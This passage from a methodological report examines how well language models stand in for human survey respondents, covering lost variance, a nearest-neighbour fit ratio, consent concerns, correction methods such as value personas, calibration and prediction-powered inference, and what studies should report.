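| Standard deviation, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

When prompts give only demographics, simulated conservatives are conservative about nearly everything, whereas real people are far less consistent. A political scientist who relied on the simulation would conclude that ideology explains more than four times as much of the variation in attitudes as it does among real people (0.57² against 0.26²). The richer prompts removed about half of each distortion.

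Newer models do not always preserve variance better. Park and colleagues found little loss of variance in GPT-4o with demographic prompts, while the later Opus 5.5 kept about half of it (0.70² = 0.49). Commercial models can also change between versions, so repeating a study a year later with identical prompts may produce a different spread.

Evidence from outside the United States is scarce. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 simulate the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey, 30 times each, on eight questions about immigration and 19 about ethics. The simulated averages were moderately accurate, but the answers again varied too little. The researchers also mapped the answers, placing two close together if the same people tended to give both, and the simulated map had little in common with the human one. Asking all the questions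 in one prompt worked at least as well as asking a few at a time and cost about 300 dollars instead of 600, but it didn't fix these problems.

### Matching the answers but not the people

A simulation can exactly match the share of people who give each answer to every question, yet include nobody whose combination of answers resembles a real person's. In this invented example, four surveyed and four simulated people say whether they believe in four things.

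| Person | God | Heaven | Hell | Life after death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Surveyed 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Surveyed 3 | no | no | no | no |
| Surveyed 4 | no | no | no | yes |
| Simulated 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Simulated 2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Simulated 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Simulated 4 | no | yes | no | yes |

Half of the surveyed people and half of the simulated ones say they believe in God, and the same is true for heaven, so comparing the answer distributions shows no difference. But all the surveyed people who believe in God also believe in heaven, while only half of the simulated ones do.

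Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure that detects this fault. They treat each respondent as a vector, here a list of 100 answers, and proceed as follows:

1. They measure the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. On an ordered scale, the difference is the gap divided by the length of the scale. For options without an order, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't.
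2. For each surveyed person, they find the nearest simulated person and note the distance.
3. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how badly the simulation fits the people it matches least well, apart from the most extreme 5 percent.
4. They do the same with each surveyed person's nearest fellow respondent, and divide the first figure by the second.

ratio = 95th percentile (person to nearest simulated person) / 95th percentile (person to nearest other person)

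A ratio of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the surveyed people as a second human sample would be. In the example, every surveyed person differs from the nearest other surveyed person on one question, a distance of 0.25. Surveyed persons 1 and 3 differ from every simulated person on two questions, a distance of 0.50. With so few people, the largest distance can be used as the 95th percentile, so the ratio is 0.50 / 0.25 = 2.

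Kumagae and Kaneko divided American respondents from the World Values Survey and the ANES into hundreds of groups by attributes such as sex and age, then compared 100 simulated people with 100 real people from the same group. The prompt for each question also included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers, so that later answers could be consistent with them. They tested six language models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, and three statistical methods. The simplest method drew each answer at random from the real answers to that question, independently of the person's other answers. A latent class model did the same after dividing the respondents into two types, each with its own distribution of answers. A copula reproduced the distribution of answers to each question and the correlation between each pair of questions.

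| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, which ignore every connection between a person's answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models, because the researchers fitted all three statistical methods to the same respondents they used for scoring. The language models had no access to those answers, and a pollster without a survey couldn't use any of these methods. As a check, the researchers fitted the methods to 100 people and scored them on 100 others. On the World Values Survey, independent draws scored 1.165, the latent class model 1.128 and the copula 1.088, all still better than the best language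 model at 1.186. On the ANES, one language model matched independent draws. The gap between the language models and a second human sample doesn't depend on these methods.

Correcting the models' answers so that every question had the right distribution lowered their ratios on the World Values Survey to between 1.13 and 1.15, which is better but still well short of the copula. Simulating 10,000 people instead of 100 didn't solve the problem either. Three of the models still had ratios of 1.09 to 1.13, while independent draws reached 1.00.

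The models failed in two ways. Some produced simulated respondents who were too typical. Llama's simulated respondents were closer to a real respondent than real respondents usually are to each other, but none resembled the unusual real respondents. Other models, such as GPT-5.4 nano on the ANES, produced combinations of answers unlike those of anyone in the survey.

Most of these runs used small or inexpensive models with little or no reasoning. Showing a model all of the simulated person's earlier answers lowered the ratio in every case. Larger models such as GPT-5.4 usually did somewhat better, but nothing the researchers tried beat the copula. They have no results for other countries. A ratio of 1.2 also doesn't directly give the error in a particular analysis, since a study of one question may need only that question's distribution.

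These results come from a different kind of test than the early success with GPT-3, which they seem to contradict. Argyle and colleagues gave the model eleven of a real person's answers and asked for one more, so most of each simulated person was real. Kumagae and Kaneko gave a model a few demographic facts and had it generate the rest. Park and colleagues' interviews also supply real information about a person, which may be why they reduce the excessive correlations. A researcher who has only a country and an age group is in the situation Kumagae and Kaneko tested.

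### What each use needs

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers should claim only what a simulation's validation can support. The same model can therefore be acceptable for one purpose but not another.

| Use | Evidence needed first | Judgement on the evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting questions | The model finds faults that human pilots also found | Reasonable, if people answer the final version |
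| Forecasting an average | Smaller errors than a simple forecast on unpublished results from the same country | Possible on some topics |
| Estimating a distribution | The right variance within and between groups | Not without human data |
| Testing a relationship | The right coefficients or effects for similar variables | Only for suggesting hypotheses |
| Speaking for a hard-to-reach group | Recent answers from members of that group | Not justified |

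Piloting is the safest use because people later correct the model's mistakes. A model might misread an ambiguous question as some respondents would, and rewriting the question is easy. But researchers also use pilots to decide how many people to recruit, and simulations are risky for this. The required sample is proportional to the inverse square of the expected effect. Even with interviews, Opus 5.5 exaggerated the effect of a typical experiment 4.9 times, so a study planned from its estimates would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people it needs.

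Forecasts of averages have had some success. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a commercial method that turns models' written replies into ratings.

In 57 surveys about personal-care products, simulated respondents reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90 percent as reliably as people reproduce their own. National averages are harder to reproduce. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that naming the country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages in the European Social Survey from −0.03 to 0.52. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries. Where an older survey exists, its results are often a better forecast than the simulation, because national values change slowly.

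When a model is used to estimate the distribution of survey answers, its answers must also vary as much as people's do. With demographic prompts, answers from Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.4 varied too little, while GPT-4o lost little of the variation. Researchers can sometimes correct this with human data, but then they are no longer using the model in place of a survey.

Relationships between variables are even riskier to simulate, because a simulation can show a clear effect where people show none. One of the five experiments in the study by Park and colleagues had no significant effect on real participants, but it had a significant positive effect on simulations built from demographics and a significant negative effect on simulations built from survey answers.

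Researchers can also arrive at a result by trying several set-ups. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices that researchers usually make freely: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how the answer scale is presented. Researchers testing a hypothesis should fix all four in advance. Anthis and colleagues recommend publishing the simulated predictions before anyone collects the human data.

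Survey organisations have their own reasons to be sceptical of synthetic respondents, which compete with their work, but they also know the difficulties of survey research well. Park and colleagues cite a September 2026 Pew Research Center report titled *Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really*.

### Where human data are thin

Simulation is most tempting, and hardest to justify, where surveys are rare, such as in poor countries, in war zones and among small minorities. To check a simulated percentage to within five points, a researcher needs a random sample of about 400 people, whose answers make the simulation unnecessary. Simulation therefore saves money only if accuracy on some questions or in some countries carries over to others.

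Little is known about how well silicon sampling, the use of models in place of survey respondents, works outside the United States. Lam and colleagues describe the evidence as overwhelmingly American, and Anthis and colleagues report that predictions were substantially less accurate for groups than for whole populations. A country that few surveys have covered is also likely to have less text by its own people in the training data, so outsiders' descriptions may make up more of what a model learns about it.

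One partial remedy is to test the model on neighbouring countries that have surveys, as though their results were unknown. If its errors there range from 4 to 15 percentage points, an estimate for the unsurveyed country should have a margin of error of at least 15 points. Even that may be too small, because the neighbours' published results may have been in the model's training data, which could make its errors smaller there than in a country with no published results. A small survey of 100 people in the country itself would be a better test than any number of simulated surveys.

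### Consent and representation

Some critics would object even to an accurate simulation. Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed proposals for simulated participants and concluded, as Anthis and colleagues quote them, that these conflict with "foundational values of work with human participants". Consent and representation are the clearest examples. Unlike a person, a simulated respondent can't refuse a question, object to its wording or withdraw, and the people it is supposed to represent may never learn that a model has answered for them. If the group is a neglected one, the simulation may give a government or company an excuse not to survey its members.

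Anthis and colleagues reply that research with human participants also excludes many people. Surveys cost too much for many students and for researchers in low-income countries, and psychology has concentrated on a small, mostly Western minority of humanity. Cheap simulations could let more researchers take part. They add that simulation research must still meet established standards such as the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people.

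The reply is convincing when models are used to pilot a survey, because a pilot can catch a badly designed questionnaire before respondents see it, and the final answers still come from people. It is much weaker when models replace respondents, because a group can be studied more without its members taking part. A Kenyan researcher who can afford only a simulation gains a tool, but the Kenyans being simulated still have no say in what the study reports about them.

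Simulating particular people also raises a problem of consent, because someone who agrees to an interview can't foresee every question a researcher will later ask the simulation. Park and colleagues obtained informed consent, restricted the data to academic research, and have not released the interviews or the simulations built from them. Researchers who use a country prompt have no agreement with anyone, so they alone decide what to ask the simulated citizens about.

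## Correcting persona answers with human data and reporting the result

When simulated answers have the wrong average or vary too little, researchers can use human data to correct them. Some corrections need old survey records, and others need new human answers to the question under study. A correction can fit the data used to make it and still fail on a new question or in a new country.

### Personas built from people's values

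In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels and colleagues tested twelve recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, on ten countries. They first placed answers from the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on the cultural map. When the model was asked to answer as a typical person, its answers fell in the Catholic European part of the map. Country prompts moved its answers toward the named countries, but consistently not all the way.

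Their remedy describes a real person's values instead of relying on the country's name:

1. They draw respondents from the target country's WVS records.
2. They turn each respondent's answers to the ten items of the cultural map into sentences beginning with "You".
3. They give the model these sentences with a different survey question and record its probability for each option.
4. They average the probabilities over all the personas.

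The sentences need careful wording because a model may infer from "you oppose homosexuality" that the person is conservative about everything. Sentences that discouraged such inferences led to smaller errors than those that didn't.

The test used 35 other WVS questions, on subjects such as work, the police and democracy. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the country's average answers better than country prompts or demographic personas did. Predictions improved most for countries that training data tend to under-represent, such as Ghana. The simpler prompts had already done fairly well for the United Kingdom. A small number of personas produced most of the improvement, and adding each persona's nationality made little further difference.

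Some of the test questions are close to the ten items in the personas. How important God is to someone is a strong hint about how important religion is to them, and their willingness to sign petitions is a hint about whether they would join a boycott. This overlap can't fully explain the improvement, since errors decreased across a wide range of questions. A harder test would compare the personas with a simple forecast that uses the same human data, such as the average answer in countries with similar positions on the map.

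### Widening the spread while keeping the average

Answers from value personas varied more than answers from country prompts, but still much less than people's. A higher temperature adds variation, but it also pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues prevent this with a second adjustment:

new probability of answer r ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(β × r)

Here p is the model's original probability for the answer, T is the temperature, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. β shifts probability towards high answers when it is positive and towards low answers when it is negative. The researcher picks T to set the spread and then finds the β that restores the original average.

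In this invented example, the model's answers lie mostly at the upper end of a five-point scale, and T is 2.

| Answer | Original | Temperature only | Temperature and β = 0.284 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 9% | 16.7% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 64% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 25% | 27.8% | 37.1% |
| Mean | 4.11 | 3.83 | 4.11 |
| Variance | 0.46 | 1.14 | 0.83 |

With T = 2, the first step takes the square roots of the probabilities, which are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, and divides each by their sum, 1.8. This lowers the mean by 0.28. The second step multiplies the weight of each answer by 1.33 relative to the answer below it, which brings the mean back to 4.11. The variance is still almost twice the original.

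The right T depends on how much people disagree, which a researcher doesn't know for a new question. Abels and colleagues therefore fitted T on all the questions except one and applied it to that one. Calibration brought the spread of the persona answers much closer to that of people's answers.

Calibration preserves the average by design, so it can't correct a wrong one. It adjusts the probabilities for one persona at a time, which makes each simulated person less predictable without making the simulated people differ more from one another on average. A researcher who draws answers from these wider distributions separately for each question may get simulated people whose answers are inconsistent with each other. Kumagae and Kaneko found a similar limit in their American data, where giving every question the right distribution improved the simulated respondents but still left them less lifelike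 than a second human sample.

### Training on surveys

Researchers who have access to a model's weights can train it on survey results. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used country-level results from two global surveys. They trained models to reduce the difference between their first-token probabilities for the answer options and the shares of people who chose each option. The trained models beat the alternatives on unseen questions, unseen countries and an entirely unseen survey. Even the best ones struggled, especially with unseen questions. Unseen questions are probably harder than unseen countries because an unseen country often resembles others whose answers to the same question were in the training data.

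Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on SubPOP, a collection of opinion-poll results 6.5 times as large as earlier ones. Training reduced the Wasserstein distance between the models' predictions and people's answers by 32 to 46 percent compared with the best alternatives. The models predicted answers for subpopulations, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a new country. Abels and colleagues cite this work when they observe that trained models do less well on questions they haven't seen.

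### Searching for a better prompt

In prompt optimisation, a program searches for a better instruction while the model stays unchanged. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, first repeated the test by Tao and colleagues on five open models. Without a country prompt, the models' answers again lay close together on the self-expression side of the map. Adding "You are a citizen of" followed by a country's name reduced their distances from the countries' human survey results.

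The researchers then used DSPy, a software package for optimising prompts. One model proposes instructions, the model under test answers the ten map items with each, and the program keeps the instruction whose answers fall closest, on average, to the countries' real positions. The researchers ran each search on 80 percent of the countries and scored the chosen instruction on the other 20 percent.

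The most thorough search, with a large model proposing the instructions, gave the biggest improvement over the handwritten prompt in four of the five models. Other settings often helped little or not at all. The larger GPT-OSS model came 4.29 closer to Jordan than its default did, but only 0.14 closer to the United States. Most of the gain for Jordan might be possible without optimisation, since Tao and colleagues' plain country prompt had already brought GPT-4o 3.74 closer.

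The countries in the final test were new, but the ten questions were the same throughout. The winning instruction may therefore work only for these questions. The researchers would also need a wrong-country control to show that the gains depend on the country named.

### Averaging a small panel of personas

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, adjust the model's answer probabilities instead of searching for an instruction. They build four personas per country from WVS records: a younger, a middle-aged and an older adult, plus a profile of the whole country. They then move the model's preference from its default toward the personas' average. They give further adjustments less weight when two separate calculations of them disagree.

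The reason for caution is that an average of conflicting answers is unreliable. In the researchers' simplified model, the best fraction of the shift to apply is

fraction = s² / (s² + v/N)

where s is the shift that is really needed, v is the variance between personas and N is their number. With s = 1, v = 4 and N = 4, the best choice is to move halfway. Nobody knows s in practice, so the method follows the general idea of the formula without calculating the fraction.

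The main test used crash dilemmas, such as whether to save younger or older people, in 20 countries. The distance from human preferences fell by 10 to 24 percent in six of the seven models and by 3 percent in the smallest. A prompt with a paragraph about the country's values barely changed the answers. The WVS has no crash dilemmas, so this result is better evidence of transfer to new questions than a test on neighbouring survey items would be.

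### Combining a small human sample with many model answers

A model that did well on earlier questions may still be wrong about the next one. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish heuristic validation, where researchers trust a model because it matched people elsewhere, from statistical calibration, where they measure its errors on the question being studied. They consider heuristic validation suitable for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis.

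Even small errors can matter if they differ between groups. Suppose a model's predictions of support for a law are 0.05 too high for religious people and 0.05 too low for everyone else. If the groups are the same size, the average is right, but the difference between the groups is off by 0.10. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which predicted labels were 90 percent accurate. Analyses that treated these labels as human data produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

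Prediction-powered inference is a form of statistical calibration that starts from the human answers:

estimate = human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for many others)

Suppose 400 surveyed people have an average support of 0.60. The model predicts an average of 0.70 for them and 0.66 for 10,000 other profiles from the same population. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.60 − 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.66) = 0.58. The model's predictions for the surveyed people are 0.10 too high on average, but an error that affects both of its averages equally cancels out in the subtraction. The remaining difference suggests that the 400 people are slightly more supportive than the population. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions are useless, λ is about zero and the estimate is close to the human average.

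A bare country prompt does not help here. It gives the model the same description of all 10,400 people, so, apart from chance, its two averages are equal and the correction is zero. The method needs personas that predict how people within the country differ.

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), predictions reduce the human sample needed to estimate an average by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. An R² of 0.5 would halve the sample, but demographic profiles rarely predict answers that well. With an R² of 0.10, a researcher who would otherwise need 400 people still needs about 360.

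Actual gains have been about this small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of 13 percent. They also report that Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, gained up to 14 percent with 100 human responses from each of two large surveys.

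The human sample and the additional profiles must come from the same population, or the researcher must reweight them to match. The researcher also can't train the model on the human answers used to correct it. The sample-size formulas become unreliable with fewer than 20 human answers. They also assume independent respondents, but many national surveys include several people from the same neighbourhood. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the model's errors still needs the model. For a cheap online poll, the researcher usually doesn't, but in a large health survey with expensive interviews, a saving of a tenth could pay for the extra work.

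The corrections differ in what they cost and in how far researchers have tested them.

| Correction | Human data needed | Tested on new questions | Tested on new countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value personas | Individual records from the target country | Yes, from the same survey | No, the country must have a survey |
| Calibrated spread | Answer distributions for other questions | Yes, from the same survey | No |
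| Training by Cao and colleagues | Country results for many questions | Yes, with weaker results | Yes |
| Prompt optimisation | Map positions of many countries | No | Yes |
| Persona panel | Survey records from the target country | Yes, on crash dilemmas | No, the country must have a survey |
| Prediction-powered inference | New answers to the question itself | Needs new human answers each time | Needs new human answers each time |

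### Why a corrected model can't be audited for its own values

A persona built from someone's answers to values questions already contains much of what the researcher wants to measure. If the prompt includes the view that abortion is never justifiable and the model then rates abortion 1 out of 10, the model has followed an instruction, so its rating is not evidence of its own values or of its knowledge about the country.

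*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of this effect. The researchers took the WVS answers of 480 people from 12 countries and had a model summarise each person's answers topic by topic. A model given the full profile then filled in the same questionnaire. Its answers matched the person's 90.78 percent of the time, counting any answer in the same range of the scale as a match. When the researchers removed the part of the profile on the topic being tested, accuracy fell to 57.4 percent.

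The lower figure is a better estimate of accuracy on a new topic. It is 5.3 percentage points higher than the result from an earlier method of writing profiles, but the gain was 13.7 points in Britain and 0.1 in Egypt. Accuracy was also higher on topics where people largely agree, so some of it may come from predicting common answers rather than from modeling the individual. Removing age, education and other demographic facts hardly changed accuracy when the profile contained the answers, but lowered it from 57.4 to 54.8 percent on a hidden topic.

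Testing a correction on the data that produced it is circular in the same way. Plotting value personas on the cultural map would be a poor test, because the map is based on the ten items already in the prompt. Abels and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring answers to other questions.

Holding out questions makes a simulation credible, but the simulation still doesn't measure the model's own values. A model that accurately simulates Ghanaians from ten-sentence descriptions could still give advice that reflects Western values to a Ghanaian user who provides no such description. Training a model on the WVS creates a similar problem, because its default answers are not those of the model people use.

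### What a report should state

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 persona studies from leading AI conferences. Forty-three percent of them targeted an unspecified general population, and only 35 percent discussed whether their personas were representative. Seventy percent linked to a code repository, but some repositories held only sample personas or incomplete scripts. The researchers searched for the word "persona" and left out social science journals, so these figures may not apply to survey research.

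Their checklist requires a defined task and target population, the source of the personas, a discussion of how realistic the interaction is, full data and code, and information about the researchers' funding and background. Researchers studying country prompts could meet all these requirements and still mistake an effect of wording for the model's knowledge of Kenya, so they need to report more. The invented results below continue the earlier example about the importance of religion, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

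| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Answers under a role-play framing |
| Human data | WVS item, wave and year of the interviews |
| Exact prompts | Full text of all ten wordings, with both option orders |
| Model and date | Full version name, dates of the runs, temperature, number of runs and refusal rate |
| Default condition | 0.45 |
| Placebo | 0.51 |
| Kenya prompt | 0.66 |
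| People in Kenya | 0.80 |
| Direction of error | 0.14 too low, an undershoot |
| Spread within Kenya | Variance of 0.02, against 0.06 among people |
| Spread between countries | Standard deviation of 0.08 between country averages, against 0.16 in the survey |
| Correction | None |

These entries show that the Kenya prompt moved the answer further in the right direction than the placebo did, but not far enough, and that the simulated people are too alike both within and between countries. The statement "country prompting reduced the error by 60 percent" would be true of the same data but would leave out most of this.

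If the researchers corrected the persona answers, the report should state which human answers they used to build the correction and which they kept for testing. A design that Hullman and colleagues describe for experiments also works for surveys. Researchers list every question they want to cover, draw some at random and collect human answers to those. They use half of the drawn questions to choose a prompt and the other half to estimate its error. The estimate holds for the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the answers, but not for questions outside the list.

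The test questions should include some on which groups of people don't differ. In 156 psychology and management experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. Testing only known differences would not have revealed the second result.

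Researchers should also publish every raw answer, including refusals and unusable replies, so that others can recalculate the results with a different measure after the model is no longer available.
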